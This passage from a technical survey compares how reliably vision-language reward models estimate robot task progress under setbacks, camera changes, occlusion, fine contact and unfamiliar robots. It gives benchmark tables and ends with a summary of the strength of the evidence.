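LOOM provides little evidence about uneven subtask lengths, because rank correlation ignores the size of changes. If true progress at four moments is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, a model that outputs 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 gets a perfect score despite a large error at the second moment. Better evidence comes from T-shirt folding, where the time needed for flattening varies a lot and SARM has lower error than ReWiND. SARM also differs from ReWiND in other ways, so uneven subtask lengths may not explain the whole gap.

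### Setbacks and retries

An existing benchmark, the Video Progress Benchmark (VPB), separates smooth executions by experts from "non-expert" ones, which contain at least one setback. It also separates seen from unseen tasks. Xu and colleagues report these combined scores:

| Method | Expert, seen task | Expert, unseen task | Non-expert, seen task | Non-expert, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
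| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GVL with GPT-6 Sol | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Robometer | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| NimCritic | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

For every method except Robometer, setbacks lowered the score more than unseen tasks did. NimCritic's score fell by 0.22 on seen tasks when the execution was non-expert, but by only 0.05 when an expert performed an unseen task. NimCritic scored highest on expert videos, while GVL with GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on videos with setbacks. Scores on videos with setbacks matter for reinforcement learning because a policy in training produces few smooth executions.

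The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of setbacks, because non-expert executions may also be slower or end earlier. If an attempt never gets past 40% progress, its true scores are closer together, so small errors change their order more easily. Still, several quite different methods show the same pattern.

Adding non-expert robot videos, which show flawed executions, to a basic training set raised NimCritic's forward correlation on VPB from 0.62 to 0.72 and its reversed correlation from 0.42 to 0.56. Training the model to predict upcoming video frames as well as progress raised the reversed correlation from 0.24 to 0.53 but lowered success accuracy from 0.86 to 0.75.

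The success decisions on VPB are hard to compare between models. On expert videos of seen tasks, the small model VLAC-Critic 2B was right 1% of the time and NimCritic 86%. Reversing all of VLAC-Critic's decisions would have made it right 99% of the time, so its low score mostly reflects a threshold for success that is far too strict. In another test, NimCritic recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts that people had selected from RoboArena. That measure doesn't count failures that the model wrongly accepts, so a model that accepted everything would score 100%.

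### Camera view and hidden objects

The *ProgressLM* benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of camera view. The image comes from the same camera as the demonstration in some cases and from a different one in others. The table shows the normalised error in per cent and the rank correlation for models that saw key images of the demonstration. ProgressLM-3B is a small model that Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained to estimate progress on other manipulation tasks.

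| Model | Error, same camera | Error, different camera | Correlation, same camera | Correlation, different camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.1 | 25.2 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Errors rose for all five models when the images came from a different camera. GPT-5 still put the images in the right order just as often, whereas Qwen2.5-VL seems to have relied heavily on how alike the images looked. Training on progress estimation reduced the overall error but didn't remove the effect of the camera. ProgressLM-3B also declined to score 11.7% of usable images from a different camera, compared with 0.1% from the same one.

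These figures measure a mismatch between a demonstration and a new image. A reward model that receives only an instruction has no reference view to match, though its training data may still show mostly certain angles. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey that image goals are sensitive to viewpoint, while language goals can omit important physical details.

A model should also recognise when it can't estimate progress. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this by editing the image or the demonstration so that the two no longer matched. The correct response was to give no score, but most models gave one anyway. InternVL3.5 38B detected relatively many of these mismatches, but when given key images it also rejected 37% of the images it should have scored. ProgressLM-3B was among the best at detecting mismatches and wrongly rejected 8.5%.

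This ability would help when a gripper blocks the view of an object, because a training system could then withhold the reward. However, the test is only indirect evidence about occlusion, because its edited images contradict the demonstration rather than hide the important object.

### Fine contact

Some subtasks depend on details too small or too brief for the reward model to detect. NimCritic reduces images to 448 by 256 pixels. If the image spans a metre of table, each pixel covers about 2.2 millimetres, so a plug that sticks out by one millimetre changes less than half a pixel. The model was trained on two frames per second, so a slip lasting a fifth of a second can fall between frames. Even a sharp image may not show whether a screw is tight.

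Training on the specific task can make the reward more reliable. HIL-SERL's success classifiers worked well in precise assembly, whereas GVL did poorly on gear removal, but these systems differ in model, camera and training data. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of how precise the contact has to be.

### Other robots and simulated images

The same reward model can be accurate on one robot and poor on another. Accuracy differs widely between the datasets in RoboReward's benchmark, but those datasets also differ in tasks, scenes and cameras. NimCritic provides some evidence that knowledge about progress can carry over between bodies. Adding about 289 hours of first-person video of people handling objects raised its combined score on VPB from 0.50 to 0.69. NimCritic didn't test adding the same amount of robot video, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

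The clearest evidence that visual realism matters is still that Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel far more reliably with realistic textures. That comparison changed little besides the textures and measured the policy itself, but it used only one pose and an early vision-language model. For newer models, the only evidence is RoboReward's poor results in MetaWorld, which may have had other causes.

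| Task feature | Effect on the reward | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Result visible in one image | More reliable | Good for software judges, from removing the text record; less direct for robots |
| Strict prerequisites | Less reliable unless the model has learned the order | Moderate; the groups of tasks differ in other ways |
| Look-alike or repeated steps | Less reliable, especially if the scene doesn't keep count | Weak; no isolated comparison |
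| Setbacks and retries | Less reliable | Moderate; similar results for several methods, but on different videos |
| More subtasks | Less reliable for most specialised models that score the whole video | Weak for the number itself; good that dividing the video improves the ranking |
| Uneven subtask lengths | Less reliable if labels follow elapsed time | Moderate; rank correlation can't detect the problem |
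| Fine contact | Less reliable | Weak; camera and training data also vary |
| Different camera view | Less reliable | Good for models that compare an image with a demonstration |
| Hidden objects | Less reliable, often without any warning from the model | Weak for occlusion in particular |
| Unfamiliar robot | Often less reliable | Weak; robots, tasks and scenes change together |
| Unrealistic images | Less reliable | Good for CLIP on one pose; weak for newer models |
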